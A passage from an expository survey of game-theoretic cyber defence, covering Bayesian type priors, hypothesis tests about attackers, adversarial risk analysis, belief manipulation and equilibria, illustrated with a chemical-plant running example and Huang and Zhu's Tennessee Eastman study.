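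Some of the ten methods calculated the prior from the game. The "utility prior" gives more probability to types against which HBA can do well. Each type's probability is proportional to the tenth power of the payoff HBA could earn against it in the first five rounds. HBA consistently earned higher payoffs with this prior than with equal probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues compare it to optimism. HBA starts by playing as if the opponent were a favourable type, gains if that is true, and otherwise soon corrects its belief.

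A plant's defender may not have time to correct a wrong prior. In the running example, the best plan earns 8.2 over five rounds against a cautious attacker and 2.3 against an aggressive one. The utility prior would therefore give the aggressive attacker a probability of about 3 in a million. The defender would need to see 12 strikes in a row before considering the two types equally likely, and a monitored plant has a 1 in 4,096 chance of surviving 12 strikes.

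Another method looks for the prior that minimises the worst expected loss from planning against the wrong type. In the example of the employee and the terrorist, the defender loses 3 by guarding against the terrorist when the employee comes, and 10 by guarding against the employee when the terrorist comes. The method gives the terrorist a probability of 10/13 and the employee 3/13, which makes the expected loss 2.3 whichever attacker comes. But this holds only if the defender draws a type at random from the prior and plans against that type alone. HBA weighs both types together, so with this prior it would always choose defence 2, losing 3 to the employee and nothing to the terrorist. Cautious priors suit security better than optimistic ones, since a defender usually loses more by underrating an attacker than by overrating one.

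### Lists that omit the true type

No prior helps if the true type isn't on the player's list. Albrecht and colleagues ask when a player with a wrong list can still complete its task, which means reaching a terminal state. They compare this player with one that plans the same way but always knows the true types. They prove four guarantees, each stronger than the one before.

| Guarantee | Condition |
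|---|---|
| If the informed player has some chance of completing the task, so does the misinformed player. | The misinformed player chooses only actions that could really lead to completion. |
| If the informed player is certain to complete the task, so is the misinformed player. | The misinformed player enters only states that the informed player might enter. |
| Both players have the same probability of completing the task. | The misinformed player chooses only actions that the informed player might choose, and future payoffs count in full. |
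| Both players have the same probability of completing the task within any given number of rounds. | A probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two courses of play. |

The first three also require that the list is not "critical". A critical list can trap the player in a set of states where it always believes it is making progress, although only actions it does not take would complete the task.

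Albrecht and colleagues use the example of a player trying to match an opponent's moves, which translates easily to a network. Suppose an operator can evict an intruder by resetting the account the intruder is using. The intruder alternates between accounts A and B, starting with A. An operator who knows this pattern resets A and evicts the intruder at once.

A misinformed operator lists two types, one that always uses B and one that repeats the sequence A, B, B. Each predicts the right account only half the time. But both correctly predict B in the second round, so the operator evicts the intruder by then at the latest. The first three guarantees hold. The fourth fails because the operator may reset B in the first round and so take longer than the informed operator.

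If the only type on the list instead alternates B, A, B, A, the list is critical. An operator who kept believing the attacker was this type would reset the wrong account every round and expect to succeed each time.

A probabilistic bisimulation pairs up the situations the two players can be in. It must pair their starting points with each other, and completed tasks only with completed tasks. From any two paired situations, both players must have the same probability of moving to each group of matching situations. If such a pairing exists, the two players finish equally often and equally fast. Suppose the intruder picks A with probability 0.6 in each round, and the operator's only type picks it with probability 0.9. This forecast is wrong in every round, but the operator still resets A, as an informed operator would, and evicts the intruder with the same probability of 0.6 per round. If the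 type instead picked A with probability 0.4, the operator would always reset B and would still evict the intruder eventually, but after 2.5 rounds on average instead of 1.7.

Efficient software can check whether a bisimulation holds. But the check compares the defender's list of types with the true types, so the defender can run it only for attackers they have thought of.

Completing a task is also a weaker aim than limiting losses. In this analysis, the player gets a payoff of 1 for reaching a terminal state and nothing otherwise. Under the first three guarantees, an eviction after a year counts as much as one after an hour. The fourth accounts for time but not damage. Suppose the operator could also evict the intruder, with the same probability, by shutting down the whole network. A wrong list that led to constant shutdowns would pass the bisimulation check and could halt production for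 weeks. Albrecht and colleagues leave the extension to payoffs for future work.

They suggest avoiding critical lists by including a type that learns the opponent's behaviour from its actions. This works only if the type can represent that behaviour. *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (Albrecht, 2016) gives the example of a person who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. A robot that assumes each move has a fixed probability learns that each probability is one third. It then expects to break even whatever it plays and never finds out that its model is wrong, even though a correct model would let it win every round.

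### Testing a hypothesis about the attacker

The posterior can't reveal such an error, because it only compares the types on the list with one another. Suppose the plant in the running example is isolated and survives ten strikes in a row. The posterior for the aggressive type is then above 99.99 per cent, but that type strikes with probability 0.6 and would produce such a run only 0.6 per cent of the time. The attacker is probably of neither type and may strike in every round.

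Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical test that works even when the predicted probabilities change from round to round. The hypothesis can be a single type or the defender's whole mixture of types and beliefs. The test runs alongside the game:

1. Record the attacker's actions, $a$. For each round, also draw an action that the hypothesis would have produced after the same history. These draws form a simulated sequence, $\hat a$.
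2. Draw many further simulated sequences, $\tilde a$, in the same way.
3. Score each sequence by how well it fits the hypothesis.
4. Compare the gap in score between $a$ and $\hat a$ with the gaps between $\tilde a$ and $\hat a$.

If $z$ is the score and $\theta^*$ the hypothesis, the gap is averaged over all the stages of play so far:

$$T(\tilde a, \hat a) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \big[ z(\tilde a^\tau, \theta^*) - z(\hat a^\tau, \theta^*) \big]$$

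Here $a^\tau$ means the first $\tau$ actions of a sequence. The p-value is the probability that a sequence generated by the hypothesis would have a gap at least as large as the attacker's. The defender rejects the hypothesis if the p-value falls below a chosen level (0.01 in the experiments).

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. The first divides the probability of each observed action under the hypothesised type by that of the type's most likely action. For the aggressive type, a strike scores 1 and a probe 0.67, so a genuine aggressive attacker averages 0.87. An attacker who always strikes averages 1, which is suspiciously high for that type. The second score compares each observed action's probability with that of an action drawn at random from the hypothesised type's distribution. The third compares the overall frequencies of the observed actions with the predicted ones.

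The experiments covered 1,000 simulated contests of 10,000 rounds each, and the hypothesis was correct in half of them. The players acted at random, with new probabilities in every round. Most combinations of scores gave the right verdict close to 100 per cent of the time. The frequency score alone did very badly, because any two such players have the same average frequencies in the long run. Ten simulated sequences were enough for 90 per cent accuracy, 50 raised it by up to ten percentage points, and 100 added almost nothing more. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

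These figures overstate how useful the test is against short intrusions, because accuracy here means the share of rounds with a correct verdict. A test that needed 100 rounds to reject a wrong hypothesis would still score 99 per cent over 10,000 rounds, but most intruders in the running example would have wrecked the plant within those first 100.

The results were also weaker when the opponents reacted to the other player. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but rejected wrong ones only some of the time. It uses only the behaviour that the player's own actions bring out, so, like the posterior, it cannot show how an intruder would react to isolation if the defender never isolates the network. Accuracy improved when the testing player acted at random, which provoked more reactions, but it stayed fairly low against the neural networks. Isolating a plant's network at random would also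 be impractical for its operator.

Whether the test can detect a wrong hypothesis also depends on the choice of scores. Suppose the hypothesis for the person who cycles through rock, paper and scissors is that each move has a probability of one third. The two scores based on the probabilities of individual actions give every move the same value, and the observed frequencies match the prediction. The test then has almost no evidence against the hypothesis unless the modeller adds a score that depends on the order of moves.

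A defender who rejects the hypothesis can try new types or fall back on a safe policy, such as the action with the best worst case. In the running example, that action is isolation, which yields at least 0.2 per round and has the lower risk of Hazard.

### Uncertain attacker payoffs

A defender can also loosen the assumptions before play begins. Even with a sound list of types, the defender may not know what each attacker gains from success. Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues (2016), in *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications*, describe a method for this from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It replaces the attacker's fixed payoff with a probability distribution:

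$$\Pr(u) = \sum_{s,\theta,a,s'} \Pr(u \mid s', a, \theta, s)\, \Pr(s' \mid a, \theta, s)\, \Pr(a \mid \theta, s)\, \Pr(\theta \mid s)\, \Pr(s)$$

Read from right to left, the formula multiplies the probabilities of a state $s$, the attacker's type $\theta$ in that state, the two sides' actions $a$, the next state $s'$ and the attacker's payoff $u$. Unlike in a stochastic Bayesian game, the next state can depend on the attacker's type as well as on the actions.

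Suppose the plant in the running example is in Normal and the defender monitors. Causing Hazard is worth 2 to the cautious attacker and 10 to the aggressive one, and everything else is worth nothing. The attacker's payoff is 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, 10 with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.76.

Chatterjee and colleagues separate this kind of chance variation from lack of knowledge, which they represent with intervals. If the defender knows only that an aggressive attacker's strike succeeds with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of a payoff of 10 is between 0.036 and 0.084, and the average payoff is between 0.52 and 1. A defence that works across the range is safer than one chosen for the midpoint.

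The method is partly circular, because the formula needs the probabilities of the attacker's actions as an input even though a game is supposed to derive those actions from the payoffs. An analyst would have to check that the actions the game produces match the ones assumed. Chatterjee and colleagues list other open problems, including how to determine a system's state from live data, how to represent payoffs realistically, and how to make the calculations work for large systems.

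### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, derives the attacker's actions from the uncertain payoffs. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), it was meant to fix problems with both game theory and conventional risk analysis. Game theory assumes too much common knowledge and tends to give overly conservative answers, while conventional risk analysis advises a single decision maker but can't represent an attacker who thinks. Adversarial risk analysis also advises only the defender, and it does not assume a common prior. The defender models the attacker's decision problem and assigns probabilities to everything about it that the defender doesn't know.

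In *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025), the defender draws possible payoffs and beliefs for the attacker, then works out the best attack given those payoffs and beliefs. After many draws, the defender uses the share of draws in which each attack is best as a forecast, and chooses the defence with the highest expected payoff against it.

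This is a small version of the running example, with one round and made-up numbers. A strike reduces the attacker's payoff by 3, and a probe doesn't reduce it. The defender thinks causing Hazard is worth 4, 8 or 14 to the attacker, and that the attacker expects monitoring with probability 0.25 or 0.75. All six combinations are equally likely. The attacker strikes if the expected gain from causing Hazard exceeds 3.

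| Value of Hazard to the attacker | Expects monitoring with probability 0.25 | Expects monitoring with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probe | Probe |
| 8 | Probe | Strike |
| 14 | Probe | Strike |

The forecast is a strike with probability one third. Monitoring is then worth 1.33 to the defender and isolating 0.73, so the defender monitors.

Each of the six combinations is a type in the stochastic Bayesian game sense, with its own payoffs and behaviour. Adversarial risk analysis can therefore supply both the types and their priors. If play continued and the defender saw a strike, the defender could rule out all but the two types that strike.

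Realistic problems have far more combinations, and often a continuous range of defences. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) divides such a range into a large but finite set of options and uses simulation where an exact solution is impractical. Camacho and colleagues use a sampler that moves at random among defences, attacks and outcomes, and visits each defence in proportion to its expected payoff, so they don't have to calculate each expected payoff separately. The defence it visits most often is the best one. The method requires all payoffs to be positive. If the defender in the example adds 3 to every payoff, the sampler spends 54 per cent of its time on monitoring and 46 per cent on isolating, so it needs a fair number of samples to separate the two. Camacho and colleagues apply the method to games with several stages and to a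 case study on disinformation.

Caballero, Banks and Wu (2022), in *Defense and security planning under resource uncertainty and multi-period commitments*, extend the approach to stochastic games. They consider an organisation that must make long-term plans without knowing what resources a higher authority will give it. They can turn the game into a Markov decision process, the one-player problem that Bellman's equation solves, because a defender with a forecast of the attacker's actions can treat those actions as chance events. For example, if the chance of a strike is one-third, the plant reaches Hazard with probability 1/6 per round under monitoring and 1/30 under isolation. Caballero and colleagues compare the resulting policies with alternatives in a counter-terrorism case.

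Game theorists object to treating the attacker as part of chance, because a model held only by the defender may miss how the attacker adapts to the defender's choice. The dispute predates the term "adversarial risk analysis". Kadane and Larkey had proposed that a player should form probabilities about an opponent and act on them, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) cites a comment on their paper. Camacho and colleagues assume an attacker who maximises expected payoff but does not think of the defender as a strategist.

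Suppose attackers in the small example learn that the defender always monitors. Those who value Hazard at 8 or 14 now strike every time, so the chance of a strike doubles to two thirds. Monitoring is then worth −0.33 instead of the expected 1.33. An equilibrium analysis accounts for this reaction and would have the defender monitor at random, about 69 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.62.

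Camacho and colleagues note that their scheme extends to attackers who reason more deeply, but the defender must then choose a depth, and a real attacker may reason one step further. A defender using HBA could instead include an attacker type that decides when to strike by tracking how often the defender monitors. The equilibrium also has a weakness, because it requires attackers to know how often the defender monitors. An intruder who gets one attempt and cannot see the defences cannot learn this, so the concern that attackers will adapt to the defender's monitoring matters most for those who return or can watch for a while before they strike.

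## Attackers who manage what the defender believes

In the running example, every probe halves the defender's odds that the attacker is aggressive. An aggressive attacker who knows this can probe twice to lower the defender's probability for that type from 0.2 to about 0.06, then begin to strike while the defender is still only monitoring.

A defender who plans one round ahead isolates the network once the probability of the aggressive type exceeds 0.69. This happens after two strikes if the attacker strikes from the start, but after four if the attacker probes twice first. A strike on a monitored plant causes Hazard half the time. If isolation shuts the attacker out for good, the two probes therefore raise the attacker's chance of success from 75 per cent to 94 per cent.

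The probes also take two rounds, during which someone may discover the intrusion by other means, so imitation suits attackers who can wait without much risk of discovery. If the chance of such discovery is 5 per cent per round, probing first still raises the intruder's chance of success from 74 to 82 per cent. At 10 per cent per round, probing first lowers the chance of success slightly, from 73 to 71 per cent.

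Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, distinguish between keeping someone from a true belief, as this attacker does, and giving them a false one. Hackers may do the second by launching "sacrificial" attacks for the defender to find and repel, so that the defender thinks the network is clean.

### Imitation as a type

The cautious and aggressive types both strike with fixed probabilities, whatever the defender believes, so neither describes an attacker who probes in order to look cautious. The defender can use Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence correctly between these two types, but this attacker chooses its actions to shape that evidence.

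The defender can add a third type, an imitator who probes twice and then strikes in every round. Suppose the imitator has a prior of 0.05, which leaves 0.76 for the cautious type and 0.19 for the aggressive one. The imitator's probability is about 0.09 after two probes and rises to 0.30 after the first strike. The predicted chance of another strike is then 0.49, just enough to make isolation the better action, so the defender isolates after one strike instead of four.

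An attacker who knows this list can probe a third time, which leads the defender to rule out the listed imitator. The defender could add a separate type for every waiting time, or a single type that may turn aggressive in any round, like the one for a hidden change of operator. The defender could also add a type whose programme calculates the defender's posterior and strikes once it is low enough. HBA, the best-response rule described earlier, can plan against any of these types, but only if the defender has thought of them and given them priors. Alternatively, the defender can work out from the attacker's payoffs when imitation is worthwhile.

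### Using a secret without giving it away

A player with secret information can use it for a quick gain or conceal it to keep a long-term advantage (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008, *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*). In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the best balance between these for zero-sum games that two players repeat many times. In these games, one of several payoff tables applies throughout, and only one player knows which.

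Suppose an attacker has malware that works on only one of two machines, A or B, with equal odds, and the defender doesn't know which. In each round the attacker attacks one machine and the defender guards one. The attacker earns 1 for attacking the vulnerable machine while the defender guards the other.

| | Malware for A: guard B | Malware for A: guard A | Malware for B: guard B | Malware for B: guard A |
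|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender sees which machine the attacker chose, but not whether the attack worked. If the attacker uses the secret at once, the defender guards the wrong machine half the time, so the attacker gains 1/2 on average in the first round. But the attacker's choice reveals the secret, so the defender guards the right machine in every later round and the attacker gains nothing more.

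If the attacker instead ignores the secret and picks a machine at random, it attacks the right machine half the time, and in half of those cases the defender is guarding the other machine. The attacker earns 1/4 per round on average, and this never falls because the defender learns nothing. The two approaches have earned the same total after two rounds, and from the third round onwards ignoring the secret has earned more.

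An attacker who knows the game lasts $n$ rounds can do slightly better by picking at random until the last round and then using the malware properly. The total is then $(n-1)/4 + 1/2$, so the secret adds only 1/4, however long the game is.

The general theorem compares the real game with one in which the informed player ignores the secret. Let $p$ be the probability that the first table applies, and $u(p)$ the value per round of the game played with the average of the tables. $\mathrm{Cav}\,u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. On a graph, it fills any dips in $u$ with straight lines. If $V_n(p)$ is the value per round of the game with $n$ rounds, then

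$$\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p) \;\le\; V_n(p) \;\le\; \mathrm{Cav}\,u(p) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for some constant $C$ that depends on the game. In the infinite game, the value is exactly $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)$. In the malware example $u(p) = p(1-p)$, which is already concave, so in the long run the attacker can do no better than ignore the secret.

Where $u$ has a dip, the informed player gains by revealing part of the secret. The player chooses early actions with probabilities that depend on the secret. These actions move the opponent's belief from $p$ to one of several new values, and the player then reveals nothing more. By Bayes' rule, the new beliefs average to $p$. The player's payoff is the average of $u$ at the new beliefs, and the highest such average is $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)$.

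A classic example of partial revelation can be recast as a game with two equally likely types of attacker, thieves and saboteurs. Each type has its own method of attack but can also use the other's. The table gives the attacker's payoff per round.

| | Guard against thieves | Guard against saboteurs | General guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief using thieves' method | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Thief using saboteurs' method | 0 | 4 | −2 |
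| Saboteur using thieves' method | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Saboteur using saboteurs' method | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If attackers always use their own method, the defender soon recognises them and sets the matching guard, so they earn nothing. If both types always use the same method, the defender learns nothing, but the general guard holds their average payoff to zero. Attackers do best by choosing their own method with probability 3/4 and the other type's with probability 1/4, then keeping to that choice for the whole game.

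A defender who sees the thieves' method then believes the attacker is a thief with probability 3/4. Guarding against thieves concedes 4 to the quarter of attackers who are really saboteurs, for an average of 1. The general guard also concedes an average of 1, and guarding against saboteurs concedes an average of 3. So the attackers earn an average of at least 1 per round, and a quarter of them spend the whole game imitating the other type.

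Aumann and Maschler also showed that the defender can hold the attacker to this value whatever bluff the attacker tries. In their method, the defender keeps a separate score for each possible payoff table. In the malware example, one score is the average payoff per round that the attacker would have earned so far if the malware worked on A, and the other is the average if it worked on B. In each round, the defender guards each machine with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds 1/4. If neither score exceeds 1/4, the defender can guard either machine. Over time, neither score can stay above 1/4 by any fixed margin. The attacker cannot mislead this defender by imitating another type, because the defence doesn't depend on a belief about the attacker's type.

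The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the defender's prior. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that the theorem fails if the informed player is unsure what the opponent believes. Such a game generally has no value, so there may be no single payoff that the attacker can guarantee and the defender can enforce. An intruder rarely knows the operator's estimates, so this case is more realistic for a plant.

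The outcome also depends on how payoffs are combined over time. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied payoffs that depend only on the long-run course of play, such as whether attacks keep succeeding forever. The informed player can still guarantee $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)$, but the opponent can't always prevent them from getting more.

*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* extends the analysis to Nash equilibria between patient players. The possible equilibrium payoffs are approximately those where, after every history, each player gets at least what they could secure on their own, and no type of the informed player would gain by mimicking another. In the malware example, revealing the secret at once fails the first condition because the attacker earns nothing after the first round, but could secure an average of 1/4 per round by ignoring the secret.

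### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each type's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from everyone's strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The attacker therefore accounts for how each action affects the defender's belief, and the defender knows that the attacker does so.

A small game in Huang and Zhu's 2018 paper illustrates this, though the numbers below are not from the paper. A network user is either legitimate or an intruder, and can request higher privileges or do nothing. Doing nothing gives everyone zero. If the user makes a request, the defender sees it but not the user's type, and then permits or restricts it. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

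| | Request by a legitimate user | Request by an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Restrict | −1, −1 | 3, −3 |

The defender does better to permit a request if the probability that it comes from an intruder is below 2/7, or about 0.29. If only 10 per cent of users are intruders, there is an equilibrium in which all users make requests and the defender permits every request, because the intruders act like everyone else and the defender can't tell them apart.

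If half the users are intruders, they can't all do this, because the defender would then restrict every request. In one equilibrium, legitimate users always make a request, intruders do so 40 per cent of the time, and the defender permits 60 per cent of requests. A request then comes from an intruder with probability 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, which leaves the defender indifferent between permitting and restricting. If intruders made requests more often, this probability would rise and the defender would restrict every request. An intruder who makes a request expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as for doing nothing.

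### Types on both sides

The defender can also have secrets. A network may contain fake files or decoy machines, and an intruder may not know how well the network's operators can detect an attack. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A dynamic games approach to proactive defense strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, therefore give both players types. The user is legitimate or adversarial, and the defender is sophisticated or primitive. An advanced persistent threat is an attacker with a specific target who stays hidden in a system for a long time, often disguised as a legitimate user. Huang and Zhu cite figures showing that US companies took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach in 2018.

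The game has a fixed number of stages. At each stage both players act at once, and each sees the other's action one stage later. A state, such as the user's location or level of access, sums up the results so far. The actions fully determine the next state, whereas in a stochastic Bayesian game chance also affects it. Payoffs can depend on both players' types and include random noise, so neither player can deduce the other's type from their own payoffs.

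Players could update their beliefs from the full history of actions, but Huang and Zhu use only the change of state. If $b^k(\theta)$ is the probability that a player gives to the other's type $\theta$ at stage $k$, and the state moves from $x^k$ to $x^{k+1}$, then

$$b^{k+1}(\theta) = \frac{\Pr(x^{k+1} \mid x^k, \theta)\; b^k(\theta)}{\sum_{\hat\theta} \Pr(x^{k+1} \mid x^k, \hat\theta)\; b^k(\hat\theta)}$$

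This saves memory, because the number of histories grows with the length of the game, while the number of states stays the same. But it discards some evidence. If two sets of actions lead to the same state, the defender treats them alike, even if only an attacker would have chosen one of them.

When a player takes an action that no type was expected to take, Bayes' rule is undefined, so Huang and Zhu reset the belief to the original prior. An intruder under heavy suspicion might therefore gain by taking such an action. The equilibrium requirement rules out strategies that would let an intruder gain this way, but a defender who used the reset rule outside equilibrium would not have this protection.

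Finding the equilibrium is harder than planning with HBA, which takes the attacker's strategies as given. Here the best strategies depend on the players' beliefs at later stages, and those beliefs depend on the strategies at earlier ones. Huang and Zhu's algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at each player's beliefs in every state at every stage.
2. Work backwards from the last stage. In every state, find strategies that are best responses to each other under the current beliefs, and carry their values back to the stage before, as in Bellman's equation.
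3. Work forwards from the first stage, using these strategies in Bayes' rule to recalculate the beliefs.
4. If the strategies are still best responses under the new beliefs, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

An exact equilibrium of this kind may not exist, so the algorithm can also stop at an approximate one, in which no type could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

### An attack on a chemical plant

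Huang and Zhu applied the model to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test case. Their attacker wants the plant to run inefficiently for as long as possible without setting off an alarm. Earlier studies mostly looked at attacks that shut the plant down, which reveals the attack, or push it past a safety limit.

| Stage | The user's options | The defender's options | The result |
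|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Email employees, managers or fake profiles | Train employees, managers or nobody | The user reaches an employee's computer, a manager's computer or quarantine |
| Privileges | Request higher privileges or do nothing | Permit or restrict | The user gets one of four levels of access |
| Sensors | Send commands with or without encryption | Monitor selectively or completely | The plant runs normally or loses money |

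Legitimate users can take all the same actions as attackers, so no single action identifies an attacker. For example, a legitimate user might encrypt commands for privacy, while an attacker does so to hide malicious ones. Complete monitoring can detect malicious commands despite the encryption, but it costs more.

Huang and Zhu took the losses for the last stage from a computer simulation of the plant. They measured the plant's hourly value as the production rate times the share of the main product times its price, minus operating costs. In one attack, the intruder doubled the readings of two sensors. The intruder lost access to one sensor after 6 hours, and the plant partly recovered over the next 16 hours. After the intruder lost access to the other sensor at hour 36, the plant took about 13 hours to return to normal.

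The defender did best when both sides knew each other's types. An attacker who could hide behind legitimate users reduced a sophisticated defender's payoff by up to $55,570. When the defender also used deception to hide its type, the reduction was $35,570, which is 36 per cent smaller. Huang and Zhu report a cut of 64 per cent, but that is the share of the loss that remained. A sophisticated defender earned up to 56 per cent more than a primitive one. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful information before the phishing stage raised the defender's payoff by up to 41 per cent and lowered the attacker's by up to 38 per cent.

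The last stage shows how hiding its type can help a defender. Attackers attacked less often when they thought the probability that the defender was sophisticated was above 0.5. Both types of defender could then save money by choosing selective monitoring more often, and the primitive defender earned as much as the sophisticated one. Primitive defenders benefit only if attackers have reason to think that sophisticated ones are common. A plant with weak defences can't create that impression on its own if attackers know that most plants are like it.

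Huang and Zhu also considered an attacker who had taken over the defence system and could set the defender's belief directly. The defender changed policy only at certain thresholds, so its payoff rose in steps as the false belief came closer to the truth. Such an attacker only needs to keep the belief just below the next threshold, not make the defender certain of a falsehood. In the running example, it was likewise enough for the attacker to stay below 0.69.

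These results depend on payoffs that are hard to estimate. The simulation covers the damage to production, but someone also has to assign values to staff training, restricted privileges and the attacker's loss from being caught. Huang and Zhu say the main challenge of their approach is identifying the payoffs and possible actions. The comparison of types also assumes that everyone plays the equilibrium, so it doesn't measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who plays differently.

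### Equilibrium or best response

With an equilibrium, the defender doesn't have to list every form of imitation, because the attacker's payoffs determine how much imitation to expect. But this requires stronger assumptions. In Huang and Zhu (2019), *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the model with types assumes that the prior is common knowledge and that both players observe the same actions or states.

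Even with a common prior, a game may have more than one equilibrium. In the game of privilege requests with 10 per cent intruders, the equilibrium in which everyone makes requests gives the defender an average of 0.7. In another equilibrium, nobody makes requests and everyone gets zero. The defender believes that any request would come from an intruder and would restrict it, so users of both types prefer to do nothing. Since no requests ever arrive, this belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, notes that choosing among equilibria in security games often requires further assumptions. A defender who computes one equilibrium cannot be sure that the attacker is playing the same one.

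The predictions also go wrong when the two sides hold different priors. Suppose half the users are intruders and the defender knows it, but the users think the defender's estimate is 10 per cent. All of them make requests, expecting permission, and the defender restricts every one. The intruders lose 3 each instead of breaking even. The defender averages 1, compared with 0.1 in the equilibrium for the true prior, but every legitimate user is locked out. The users' mistake helps the defender here, but neither side would have predicted the outcome from its own equilibrium.

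Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) argue in *Learning to play Bayesian games* that experience brings players with different priors to an equilibrium only under quite restrictive assumptions. Players have to learn both how often each type occurs and how each type behaves, and the same observations often inform them about both. An attacker who sees enough plants to learn how sophisticated and primitive defenders each behave will usually also learn how common each kind is. That attacker's prior then moves towards the truth, and if the defenders learn as much, the priors no longer differ. If the attacker can't tell the two kinds apart even afterwards, mistaken beliefs about how common they are and how they behave may persist, and the players need not be in equilibrium.

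Learning may also fail to bring play close to an exact equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that play eventually comes close to an approximate one. In *Limits to Rational Learning*, Levy (2014) used a six-player game to prove that play need not come close to an exact one.

In certain widely spaced rounds of Levy's game, four of the players assign probability $\delta_n^3$ to an action that another player never takes in those rounds. This error leads them to choose one of their own actions with probability $1/2 + \delta_n$ instead of $1/2$. Levy lets $\delta_n$ shrink so that the sum of its cubes is finite but the sum of its squares is infinite, as when $\delta_n$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The errors in belief are then small enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to apply. But the errors in behaviour accumulate, so someone who watched the whole infinite game could tell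 with certainty that the players weren't following any exact equilibrium.

This should worry a plant's defender less than the problem of different priors, because Levy's players lose little by staying far from equilibrium in the statistical pattern of their play. Levy points out that the example depends on precisely chosen payoffs, and leaves open whether the same can happen in typical games. *A Learning Theory for the Concept of Harsanyi-Nash Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Leoni, 2003) gives conditions under which Bayesian players in a stochastic game do come arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

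A defender can combine the two approaches by calculating an equilibrium and adding the attacker's part of it to HBA's list as one more type. The list then covers an attacker who manages the defender's beliefs as well as careless attackers whom an equilibrium would leave out. But this gives up some of the equilibrium's protection. In the game with 50 per cent intruders, the defender is indifferent after each request, and only the 60 per cent rate of permission keeps the intruders in check. HBA has no reason to choose that rate. If it permitted every request, intruders who noticed would make one every time. (A defender who can announce a policy in advance is in a different position, which a later section covers.)

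### Defences that learn

Recent work tries to relax these assumptions by having the players learn, as in the 2026 model of risk-averse players mentioned earlier. Zhu describes security games in which attackers, defenders and ordinary users all have private types and may see only noisy signals of what has happened. The players may not share a common prior, and they may reason only a few steps ahead or settle for an action that is good enough. Zhu proposes that agents built on large language models could play such games. Game theory would specify the incentives and the structure of the interaction, while the language model would help an agent reason about its opponents and turn a strategy into working software. Zhu adapts both the Nash equilibrium and games in which one side moves first to these agents.

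Other learning defences do without types. In one scheme from Huang and Zhu's chapter on strategic learning, the defender keeps changing the system's configuration so that attackers can't rely on a known weakness. Neither side sees the other's actions or knows the payoffs in advance. The defender keeps a running estimate $\hat r_t(c)$ of the damage under each configuration $c$ and adjusts the probability $f_t(c)$ of using it:

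$$f_{t+1}(c) = \frac{f_t(c)\, e^{-\hat r_t(c)/\epsilon}}{\sum_{c'} f_t(c')\, e^{-\hat r_t(c')/\epsilon}}$$

The defender becomes more likely to use configurations that have suffered less damage. A larger $\epsilon$ slows this change, which matters because frequent switching makes the system harder to use. The attacker learns in the same way. If the process settles with both sides still using all their options, they have reached an equilibrium of the underlying zero-sum game. But an attacker who understands the rule could leave one configuration alone until the defender uses it most of the time, and then attack it.

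The same chapter describes a honeypot network, a set of decoy machines that imitates the real system so the defender can study intruders. At each decoy, the defender chooses whether to eject the intruder, record what they do, or interact with them a little or a lot. The defender learns from experience which choice yields the most useful information. In the example, heavy interaction was worthwhile only at the decoy database, the intruder's main target. Huang and Zhu assume that intruders don't recognise the decoys and so won't interfere with the learning. Intruders who did recognise them could fake their behaviour to mislead the defender.

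## Hidden states, false alarms and what the attacker is assumed to know

Most of the defenders described so far see every action the attacker takes, sometimes one step late. In a real network, the defender mostly sees alerts from detection software, which misses some attacks and flags some harmless activity as suspicious.

### Alerts instead of actions

In the running example, the defender saw two strikes and then a probe, and gave the aggressive type a probability of 0.53. Suppose instead that the defender sees only alerts and whether the plant is still running. A strike triggers an alert with probability 0.6, and a probe triggers one with probability 0.1. While the defender monitors, each round can end in three ways.

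| | Alert, plant survives | No alert, plant survives | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Aggressive | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

An alert multiplies the odds on the aggressive type by 0.22/0.14, or about 1.6, whereas a visible strike tripled them. After two alerts and a quiet round, the posterior for the aggressive type is only 0.28. The plant's survival is now also evidence that few strikes are taking place, though it gave the defender no information about the attacker when strikes were visible.

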